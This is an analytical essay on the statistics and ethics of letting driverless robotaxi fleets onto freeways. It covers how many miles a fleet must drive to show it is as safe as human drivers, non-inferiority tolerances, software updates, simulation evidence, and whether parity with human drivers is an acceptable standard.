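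The number of miles needed to show a given improvement over human drivers is inversely proportional to the human crash rate, which is lower on freeways. In the areas that Scanlon and colleagues studied, a fleet would need 1.7 to 2.8 times as many miles on freeways as on streets for injury crashes, and 1.2 to 5.3 times as many for fatal crashes.

### Why parity needs a tolerance

If the fleet's rate equals the human rate, the formula's denominator is zero and the required distance is infinite. Driving can only show that the fleet's rate lies within a range, which narrows as the miles add up, so it can never prove that the two rates are exactly equal.

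The lack of a significant difference is also not evidence that a fleet is as safe as human drivers. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles on Phoenix's freeways and has four vehicles in injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 3.5. The difference isn't significant, but the fleet's true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the human rate to almost three times as high.

A regulator who wants parity therefore has to decide how much worse than people a fleet can be and still pass. The test needs a limit only on the dangerous side, because a fleet shouldn't fail for being safer than people. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, whereas an equivalence test sets limits on both sides of the human rate. Kalra and Paddock suggest a non-inferiority test for a policy that would allow cars slightly worse than human drivers.

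Suppose the regulator allows up to 20% more injury crashes than people have on Phoenix's freeways. People have 0.7 vehicles in such crashes per million miles, so the limit is 0.84. Over 250 million miles, we would expect 175 vehicles in such crashes with human drivers and 210 with a fleet exactly at the limit. Because an unsafe fleet could have fewer crashes by luck, the fleet passes only if it has no more than about 186. A fleet that was really 20% worse than people would then pass only one time in 20, while a fleet exactly as safe as people would pass about four times in five.

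The distance depends heavily on the tolerance. These figures are for a fleet that is exactly as safe as people on Phoenix's freeways.

| How much worse the fleet may be | Miles, injury crashes | Miles, fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 940 million | 120 billion |
| 20% | 250 million | 32 billion |
| 50% | 47 million | 6 billion |
| 100% | 14 million | 1.9 billion |

A fleet that is safer than human drivers needs fewer miles to pass. With a tolerance of 20%, a fleet that was actually 20% safer would need about 58 million miles for injury crashes, but still about 7.5 billion for fatal crashes.

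A larger tolerance shortens the test but could lead to more deaths. About 6,400 people died on American freeways in 2024, so if every vehicle there had a death rate 20% higher than today's, about 1,300 more people would die each year. A regulator might still accept a 20% tolerance for a small fleet, since the likely harm is small and the regulator can tighten it as the fleet drives more miles.

### Software updates

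These calculations all assume that the fleet's crash rate stays the same throughout the test. Waymo changes its software often, and Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Henry Liu, the University of Michigan engineer, also doubted that it made sense to combine records from several software versions. Waymo's head of safety research, Trent Victor, answered that every major update goes through rigorous testing and a readiness review.

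If Waymo started counting from zero every three months, each version would have about 50 million miles. Over that distance on streets, human drivers would have had about 190 vehicles in injury crashes, which is plenty for a comparison, but only about one in a fatal crash, so no version would have a meaningful record on deaths. Keeping the whole record assumes that updates don't make the cars more dangerous. A sensible compromise is to keep the long record for rare crashes and check each new version for a sudden rise in minor crashes.

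### Why minor crashes can mislead

Measuring the rate of minor crashes takes far fewer miles than measuring the rate of deaths, but a fleet with fewer minor crashes won't necessarily have fewer deaths, because the mix of crash types is different among fatal crashes. For example, a freeway fleet might have half the human rate of front-to-rear and lateral crashes, twice the human rate of crashes that involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or an oncoming car, and the same rate as people for all other types. With the typical freeway crash mix, it would have about 28% fewer police-reported crashes and about 31% more fatal ones.

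It would take about 60 million miles on Phoenix's freeways to detect this fleet's improvement in police-reported crashes, but about 16 billion to detect its increase in fatal crashes. For years, the fleet would appear safer even though it was more deadly.

An early record of no pedestrian crashes also wouldn't mean much. Scanlon and colleagues note that pedestrians are involved in at most 1% of police-reported freeway crashes, so human drivers would probably have none over a few tens of millions of miles either. Their figures for Phoenix imply a human rate of about 1.5 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles. By the zero-event rule, a fleet there would need to drive at least 190 million miles without a pedestrian crash to show that it was better than human drivers at avoiding them.

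Serious injuries are a useful middle ground because they happen more often than deaths and resemble them more than minor crashes do. The Argument uses them to argue that Waymo's cars are safer than people. Waymo's estimated reduction in serious-injury crashes on streets is 95%, and at least 87% after allowing for chance. Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher whom Zipper interviewed, prefers deaths because they are the most accurate measure and records of serious injuries are more likely to be incomplete. His concern is fair, but missing police reports are unlikely to explain a gap this large. There is no comparable record of serious injuries on freeways yet.

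### Evidence other than crash counts

Developers have to decide whether to launch before they have a crash record. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a natural pause after a new technology goes on the road, when there are forecasts of its safety but too few miles to check them.

Simulation can fill some of that gap. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that tests driving software in realistic traffic. Its developers ran Autoware Universe, a freely available driving program, through about 6,000 test episodes. They estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate, even though the software had perfect information about its surroundings.

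Simulators can also make rare events more common. In importance sampling, a simulator might produce dangerous lane changes 1,000 times as often as they really happen and then count each resulting crash as one thousandth of a crash. This saves a lot of computing time, but any error in the estimate of how often those lane changes really happen carries over to the estimated crash rate.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) addresses this problem in a driving test for automated cars. The simulated human drivers in the test make mistakes, and the developers adjust the frequency of each kind until the mix of crashes matches real statistics. The developers assume that doubling the frequency of a mistake doubles the crashes it causes. A simulator that is wrong by a factor of two can be used to detect software that crashes 2,000 times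 too often, but not to determine whether a car is within 20% of human performance.

Near misses, such as hard braking or passing too close to another car, are far more common than crashes, so a fleet can record many of them quickly. But like minor crashes, they may not predict fatal ones. A car that brakes early and often might have many near misses and few crashes. Near misses are more useful for finding particular faults, such as Waymo cars entering closed freeway lanes.

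Reading crash reports one by one also helps. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a reporter reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. In one freeway crash, a pickup collided with another vehicle while one of them was trying to pass a Waymo. The pickup went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. A crash rate wouldn't show whether the Waymo's speed had contributed.

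A safety case can bring all of this evidence together before the cars launch. It can cover hazards too rare to show up in any crash count, such as a wrong-way driver, but only if the company has thought of them. Koopman expects people to judge robotaxis incident by incident in the meantime, because it will be years before anyone knows their overall record at scale.

Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot programs, with rules that regulators revise as they learn more. A pilot could rule out a very high death rate fairly quickly. If a fleet drove 50 million freeway miles without a death, its death rate would almost certainly be below 6 per 100 million miles, about ten times the human rate. But that result wouldn't show that the fleet was as safe as people, because a fleet twice as dangerous would have a 57% chance of getting that far without a death, compared with 76% for a fleet as safe as people.

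## The case for accepting human-level safety on freeways, premise by premise

Suppose a driverless fleet has driven enough freeway miles to show that it crashes about as often as human drivers there. The case for letting it carry passengers has five premises.

1. The risk of driving on freeways is already low.
2. A fleet that only matches human drivers adds no harm.
3. Freeway service brings other gains: shorter trips, access for people who can't drive, and experience that improves the software.
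4. Requiring a tenfold improvement would delay those gains.
5. The crashes that remain are acceptable, both in kind and in who suffers them.

If all five premises hold, regulators have little reason to keep the fleet off freeways. Most people who defend parity, or something close to it, are talking about driving in general. In RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Nidhi Kalra wrote that it seems sensible to allow driverless cars once they are safer than the average human driver. She also asked whether to allow some that weren't quite as safe, since they might improve faster in use. Koopman accepts an average crash rate no worse than people's, but only as one condition among several.

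### How low the risk is

In 2023, freeways had 0.59 deaths per 100 million miles, or an average of one per 170 million miles. Someone who drives 5,000 freeway miles a year would take about 34,000 years to drive that far. A tenfold improvement in safety would prevent 0.53 deaths per 100 million miles on freeways and 1.44 on streets, or 2.7 times as many on streets.

For a small fleet, being ten times safer than human drivers on freeways, rather than just as safe, would prevent very few deaths. If Waymo drove 20 million freeway miles a year, about a tenth of its current total mileage, human drivers would have about 0.12 deaths over the same distance. A tenfold improvement would prevent about one death every nine years. Over the other 180 million miles, on streets, the same improvement would prevent about 2.6 deaths a year.

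The number of lives at stake grows with the number of driverless cars. About 6,400 people died on American freeways in 2024. If driverless cars took over a tenth of freeway driving and were as safe as human drivers, roughly 640 people would still die each year in that share of driving, compared with 64 if the cars were ten times safer. So the premise is much stronger for a pilot than for a technology that replaces a large share of human driving.

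Marco Conner, policy counsel to Families for Safe Streets, a group of crash victims and bereaved relatives, rejects the comparison with human drivers altogether. In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), he points out that commercial flying is up to 1,000 times safer per passenger-mile than driving. He says judging driverless cars by human drivers is like judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no belt.

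The seat belt comparison is a little unfair. A belt that adds no protection is useless, while a car that drives as well as a person still gets someone to work. But Conner is right that "low" depends on the comparison. Freeways are safe compared with streets, which is a good reason to work on streets first but doesn't make a preventable death on a freeway matter less.

### Whether parity adds harm

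Parity adds no harm if every freeway mile in a robotaxi replaces a mile that a person would have driven on the same freeway. But some passengers would otherwise have stayed at home or taken a train, and Koopman notes that cars as safe as today's are still more dangerous per passenger-mile than mass transit. A regulator would also have to allow some tolerance, so a fleet that passes the test could be slightly more dangerous than human drivers.

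Freeway service also replaces trips that robotaxis already make on streets, where Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers. Moving those trips to freeways could mean more injuries if the cars only matched human safety there.

A robotaxi could make a 20-mile trip entirely on streets, or drive 16 miles on a freeway with two miles of streets at each end. For streets, this example assumes the robotaxi has Waymo's crash rate through June 2026, which is 0.56 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.81 in Atlanta. For freeways, it assumes the robotaxi matches the human rates that Scanlon and colleagues found for 2023, which are 0.7 in Phoenix and 2.4 in Atlanta.

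In Phoenix, a million robotaxi trips on streets would result in 11.2 robotaxis being in injury crashes (20 × 0.56), compared with 13.4 for a million trips by freeway (16 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.56). The table also includes figures for a person driving the freeway route, using Waymo's human rates for the street miles (1.95 in Phoenix and 6.44 in Atlanta).

| Vehicles in injury crashes per million 20-mile trips | Phoenix | Atlanta |
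|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi on streets only | 11.2 | 16.2 |
| Robotaxi by freeway, at parity there | 13.4 | 41.6 |
| Person driving by freeway | 19.0 | 64.2 |

Moving robotaxi trips to the freeway raises the injury crash rate by 20% in Phoenix and multiplies it by 2.6 in Atlanta. A standard that only requires robotaxis to match human drivers is laxer where people drive worse, so the same rule allows a fleet to cause much more harm in Atlanta than in Phoenix.

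In both cities, a person driving the freeway route has the highest injury-crash rate because the robotaxi is much safer on the four street miles. Replacing that drive with a robotaxi trip reduces injury crashes, even though the robotaxi only matches human drivers on the freeway. If every passenger would otherwise have taken one of the other two options in the table, injury crashes would fall overall as long as more than 29% of passengers in Phoenix, or 53% in Atlanta, would have driven the freeway route. Faster trips should attract people who would otherwise drive, but without data on what passengers would have done, nobody can say whether a real service exceeds those thresholds.

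The robotaxi could also be safer than human drivers on freeways. For the freeway route to be as safe as the street route, the car's freeway rate would have to be 20% below the human rate in Phoenix and 66% below it in Atlanta. The estimate based on the freeway crash mix is a reduction of about 64%, which would be more than enough in Phoenix and just short in Atlanta.

These rates come from different sources, and the differences matter more in Phoenix than in Atlanta:

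- **Chance.** Waymo's Phoenix rate is based on about 52 crashes, and its true rate could be as high as 0.74, above the freeway rate of 0.7. The Atlanta rate is based on only about seven crashes, but even its upper limit of about 1.7 is well below 2.4.
- **Unreported crashes.** Without the correction for crashes that police never recorded, the human freeway rate would be about 0.48 in Phoenix, making the freeway the safer route, and about 1.6 in Atlanta, still twice Waymo's street rate.
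- **Year and place.** The freeway rates are county averages for 2023. Waymo's record runs to mid-2026, and its human street rates reflect the neighborhoods where its cars drive.
- **Severity.** An injury crash can mean a sore neck or a death, and freeway crashes happen at higher speeds.

The comparison is less clear for deaths. At parity with human drivers, a freeway fleet would have about 5 vehicles in fatal crashes per billion miles in Phoenix and 14 in Atlanta. Waymo's cars have had about 10 per billion miles across all their cities, but that figure comes from three crashes. Deaths could therefore rise or fall, though the extra injuries in Atlanta are fairly well supported.

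### Time, access and experience

If the freeway saves 20 minutes on the 20-mile trip, a million trips save about 333,000 hours. If those trips would otherwise have been robotaxi trips on streets, and robotaxis match human drivers' safety on freeways, moving the trips to the freeway would put about two more vehicles in injury crashes in Phoenix and 25 more in Atlanta. Passengers would save roughly 150,000 hours for each additional vehicle in an injury crash in Phoenix and 13,000 hours, or about a year and a half, in Atlanta.

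Many people would accept even the Atlanta trade, because they make similar ones whenever they drive. Kalra makes this point about travel in general. A reader who replied to Koopman's essay on acceptable safety argued that a strictly enforced 40 mph limit on interstates would reduce crashes, but society wouldn't accept it. The reader concluded that the value of trips people would have skipped without robotaxis has to count alongside the added risk.

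Driverless cars improve access, though most of that gain doesn't depend on freeways. Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) argues that they can let older people and people with visual impairments get to jobs and health care without depending on others. Robotaxis already do this on streets. Using freeways lets these passengers reasonably go farther, which matters most in spread-out areas like Phoenix. A blind passenger who now pays someone to drive them on the freeway would face no more risk there in a robotaxi that was as safe as a human driver.

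The value of experience depends on how the software learns. Waymo can collect freeway miles without passengers by testing with a trained specialist in the car. But a specialist in every car is expensive, and small test fleets add miles slowly. The argument about delay therefore depends mainly on how much a public service speeds up learning.

### What a delay would cost

The best-known argument against waiting comes from Kalra and David Groves in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing driverless cars for consumer use once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the comparison with two scenarios.

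| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First year on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than people | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, self-driving cars become about 90% safer than people by 2035. That is only five years before the late scenario begins, so much of the gap of 520,000 lives probably comes from earlier adoption. By 2040, drivers in the early scenario have had 20 years to get used to self-driving cars and replace their old cars.

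Kalra and Groves simulated 500 such futures. In most of them, early introduction saved more lives in the near term. In the long term, waiting led at best to a similar number of deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early introduction could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

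The result depends on assumptions about how quickly the cars improve. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model whose user chooses how safe the cars are at first, how quickly they improve and how quickly people adopt them. The model then calculates the resulting deaths. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could work out about as well as deploying early if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, but they considered such improvement implausible.

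Waymo's street record suggests that it is more plausible than they thought. The company reached an 82% reduction in injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, a distance that Americans together drive in about 45 minutes. Its cars became much safer than people while making up a tiny share of traffic. They carried paying passengers during most of that time, so the record suggests that a limited public service may be enough, but it isn't evidence that a company can manage without any. Whether the same is true on freeways is unknown.

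It is also hard to know when a car has reached the threshold. Kalra raised this problem herself, and Koopman and Widen argue that a small reduction in deaths can't be measured early on. By the formula that Scanlon and colleagues use, a fleet that was 10% safer than people on Phoenix's freeways would need to drive about 1.1 billion miles there to show it for injury crashes, and about 140 billion for fatal ones. In practice, then, a policy of allowing cars as soon as they are 10% safer means allowing cars that someone believes are 10% safer, and they could turn out to be 10% more dangerous.

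Koopman and Widen also object to exposing today's road users to more risk so that future ones benefit. They add that a fair calculation would have to discount future benefits because they are uncertain. The objection applies to Kalra's suggestion of allowing cars that aren't quite as safe as people. It is much weaker against a fleet that is truly as safe as human drivers, because the total risk to today's road users doesn't rise.

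RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless car project. RAND says that neither he nor those companies influenced the report. The disclosure is a reason to look closely at the report's assumptions, which the two researchers published.

Both sides of the debate compare the decision to a medical trial. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) describes an essay in which Jonathan Slotkin likened Waymo's results to a trial that researchers stop early because the treatment clearly works. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents the objection that people could also cite lives lost during a delay to cut short the trial of any new cancer drug. Schneier finds both arguments compelling.

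Slotkin's comparison fits the streets, where the effect is large. A freeway fleet that is only as safe as human drivers is more like a new drug that works exactly as well as the old one. Doctors may still want the drug if it is easier to take, but saving lives would not be a reason to rush it to patients.

### RAND's argument at exact parity

The number of lives a fleet saves in a year is the miles it drives, times the human death rate per mile, times the fraction by which it cuts that rate. At exact parity with human drivers that fraction is zero, so the fleet saves nobody on freeways, however far it drives. Starting service early therefore saves lives only if the cars get better.

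If a fleet drove a billion freeway miles a year and improved steadily over ten years from parity with human drivers to a 90% lower death rate, it would have about 32 deaths, compared with about 59 for human drivers over the same distance. Keeping the fleet off freeways until it was ten times as safe would result in about 27 more deaths, assuming that it improved just as fast in testing. If it improved more slowly without passengers, the delay would last longer and more people would die. If it never got better than parity, the delay would cause no additional freeway deaths.

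The early years of such a service save the fewest lives, because the cars are barely safer than human drivers. If regulators admitted the same fleet only once its death rate was half that of human drivers, after about five and a half years, the delay would lead to about 8 deaths instead of 27. A fleet driving 20 million freeway miles a year would save only about half a life over the decade.

A delay would cause one harm that doesn't depend on improvement. Some people would drive themselves by freeway instead of taking a robotaxi, and they are more likely than a robotaxi to crash on the streets at each end of the trip. By the trip calculation, each million such trips would add about 6 vehicles in injury crashes in Phoenix and 23 in Atlanta.

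The appeal to lives saved is therefore much weaker for freeways at parity than for streets. In *Selling AI* (2019), Bailey and Erickson argued that promoters' appeals to safety crowd out other ways to make roads safer and have narrowed the discussion of what self-driving cars might be good for. Zipper makes a similar point about cheaper safety measures. The Argument replies that robotaxis cost taxpayers nothing and don't stop a city from building bike lanes or installing speed cameras. That is a good reason not to ban robotaxis, but at parity a company would have to defend its freeway service on grounds of convenience.

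### Who bears the harm

A fleet can match human drivers' total death rate and still make freeways more dangerous for some people. Of every 100 fatal freeway crashes, roughly 24 involve a single vehicle and 15 involve a pedestrian. If a fleet had 12 single-vehicle crashes and 27 pedestrian crashes instead, the total would be the same. Its passengers would be safer, but the risk to people on foot, such as road workers and stranded drivers, would be 80% higher.

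Koopman uses a more extreme example, in which robotaxi passengers face no risk while the risk to pedestrians triples. About 7,500 pedestrians died in the United States in 2022, so tripling that number would still cut total traffic deaths from roughly 40,000 to about 22,600. But the added deaths would be among people who couldn't afford a robotaxi. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall, who doubted that the public would accept a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians.

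The objection predates any large robotaxi service. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) discusses the claim that anything slowing automation harms the people who die in the meantime, and cites the ethicist Patrick Lin's reply that a drop in total deaths may still be unethical if it makes one group safer by putting another at greater risk. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) suggests weighing how vulnerable people are, and whether they chose the risk and consented to it. Road workers haven't consented to the risk, while passengers have at least chosen to get in, although Waymo's app decides when to take the freeway.

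Defenders of parity can answer that road workers never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, and are no worse off if that risk stays the same. This is a good answer, but it requires parity for each group of people, not just in total. A 2020 European Commission report on ethics similarly recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls.

Pedestrian crashes are so rare on freeways that crash statistics will take a long time to show whether self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers for each group of road users. On streets the evidence is reassuring, since Waymo's cars have had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had. But the closed-lane incidents that led to California's freeway ban put road workers at risk, the group that would be hurt if self-driving cars shifted risk from some road users to others.

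How victims are compensated also affects whether the remaining harm is fair. Families for Safe Streets wants the industry to pay into a shared fund that would compensate people up to a set amount without proof of fault. Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on driving automation, supports automatic compensation but not the shared fund. In Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), he warns that the safest companies would pay for the crashes of the most dangerous ones.

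### Errors that an attentive driver would not make

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran the person over, stopped, and then dragged the person underneath it as it pulled over. Koopman lists five failures in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*. The car sped up toward a person in a crosswalk, didn't react when it detected the first collision, braked too late, didn't call for help, and drove on with someone under it. Ordinary drivers might do any of the first four, but Koopman argues that no reasonable driver would have done the fifth.

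Koopman expects people to judge driverless cars one crash at a time, by asking whether they themselves would have avoided it. A fleet that was 10% safer than human drivers, or even twice as safe, would still produce a steady flow of crashes that people think they would have avoided. He imagines robotaxis cutting 40,000 deaths a year to 40, with all 40 so horrifying that a human driver who caused them would seem to have done it on purpose. He isn't sure the public would accept robotaxis even then. He thinks people might become more forgiving if companies proved that their cars were 10 or 100 times as safe.

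The Argument's reply, that odd mistakes should be weighed by how often they happen, works for a fleet with 80% fewer crashes than people but counts against a fleet at parity. If Goodall's two-thirds ratio for model driving holds on freeways, about 33 of every 100 human crashes happen because drivers fall short of that standard. A fleet that lacks those human failings but still has 100 crashes must have about 33 that a careful person would have avoided, caused by failings of its own. People find these crashes the hardest to forgive.

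A death is equally bad for the victim whether a drunk driver or a software error caused it. But a company can find and fix a software error, and if it knows about one and keeps its cars on the road, it is choosing to take that risk. Under Koopman and Widen's reasonable-driver test, the company would be liable if its car caused a crash that an attentive person would have avoided, however good the fleet's average safety record.

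Public reaction matters even to someone who cares only about the number of deaths. Kalra said that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry, which might lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She concluded that the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

In Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), Miller asks whether a robotaxi should have to match a professional driver. Miller points out that we expect more of bus and taxi drivers than of other drivers, and robotaxis do the same job. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo's defenders said that a person would have hit the child harder. Under Koopman's standard, the question is whether a careful driver would already have slowed down on a street full of children and double-parked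 cars.

He takes seriously the risk that, under a higher standard, drunk or exhausted people may drive the miles that robotaxis don't. But he thinks this argument goes too far, since it would justify any system safer than the average driver, however it behaved around children. He suggests strict rules for places where the danger is obvious, including school zones and active construction sites. Such rules would suit freeways, because a regulator can check whether a car slows down for cones long before there are enough crashes to judge its safety.

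### One fault in every car

Because every car in a fleet runs the same software, a bad update can cause many crashes before the company reverses it. Koopman and Widen also worry about events that hit the whole fleet at once, such as a power cut that darkens traffic lights or an overloaded phone network. On a freeway, the danger would be that many cars stop in their lanes at the same time.

Such faults matter even if the average number of deaths is the same. Suppose two fleets each average five deaths a year. One has about five every year, while the other has a one-in-ten chance each year of a fault that kills 50 people and otherwise has no deaths. The second fleet has a 35% chance of going ten years without a death. The usual mileage calculations would badly overstate how much that clean record proves, because they assume that crashes happen independently.

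People may also reasonably prefer the first fleet. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* compares the risk of a nuclear meltdown, which people fear and tend to overrate, with the risk of traffic deaths, which they tend to underrate. Society may decide that a net gain in safety isn't worth a particularly frightening risk.

Shared software has an advantage too, as Koopman and Widen acknowledge. When one car's mistake leads to a fix, every car gets the fix, while each new generation of human drivers has to learn not to text. This helps only if the fix works. Waymo updated its whole fleet in June 2026 to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, but they were entering them again by October.

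A company can limit the damage from faulty software by sending each update to a few cars first and by keeping few cars on freeways until the software has proved safe there. It could match the average human crash rate without taking either precaution, so a regulator would have to require them separately.

### Different bars for different roads

The Gain and Guard Rule, which Families for Safe Streets published in June 2026, is the proposal that comes closest to setting different bars for different roads. The group's *Safety First, Always* would require a fleet to have rates of deaths, injuries and crashes at least ten times lower than people's, averaged over all the conditions in which it may drive, and to be no worse than people in any one of them. Its *Families Impacted by Traffic Crashes Set the AV Safety Agenda* describes whether cars should match or surpass human drivers as a central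 controversy, and sides with surpassing them.

A service that only matched people on freeways could pass if it did well enough on streets. But its average safety advantage would shrink quickly as it drove more freeway miles. Suppose a fleet is 20 times as safe as people on streets and exactly as safe on freeways, and people crash half as often per mile on freeways as on streets. Once freeways make up more than a tenth of its miles, the fleet is no longer ten times as safe as people overall.

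Miller, who helped with the framework and endorses it, writes that Waymo has already reached the tenfold level. That is true of serious-injury crashes, which Waymo's cars have 95% less often than human drivers. But the rule also covers injuries and crashes in general, and Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes, which makes them only about 5.6 times as safe by that measure. As written, the rule would keep even Waymo from full-scale service on streets.

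Families for Safe Streets proposes to address the worry about delay by introducing the cars in stages. A fleet two or four times as safe as human drivers could run supervised pilots, and only full commercial service would require a fleet ten times as safe. This would preserve much of the intended benefit of RAND's early introduction, if limited service is enough for the cars to improve. It would also exclude a freeway-only fleet that was only as safe as human drivers, because that fleet would have no safer street miles to raise its average.

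Miller's main reservation is about requiring self-driving cars never to be worse than people in any single set of conditions. The more finely a regulator divides the driving record, the fewer crashes each part contains, and one unlucky crash in a small area could disqualify a whole fleet. He suggests judging each part by injuries, insurance claims and traffic violations instead of deaths, and agreeing in advance on how many miles are needed before a result counts. Freeways are a large enough category for this to work for injuries, but not for deaths.

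Other writers want a separate baseline for each kind of road but the same safety multiple on all of them. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends basing the risk target on losses in the conditions where the car will drive, not on a national average, and checking whether vulnerable road users face more risk. A tenfold rule set this way would be strictest on freeways, where people already drive most safely. The Gain and Guard Rule is more lenient on freeways, because it lets a company make up for ordinary performance there with excellent performance on streets.
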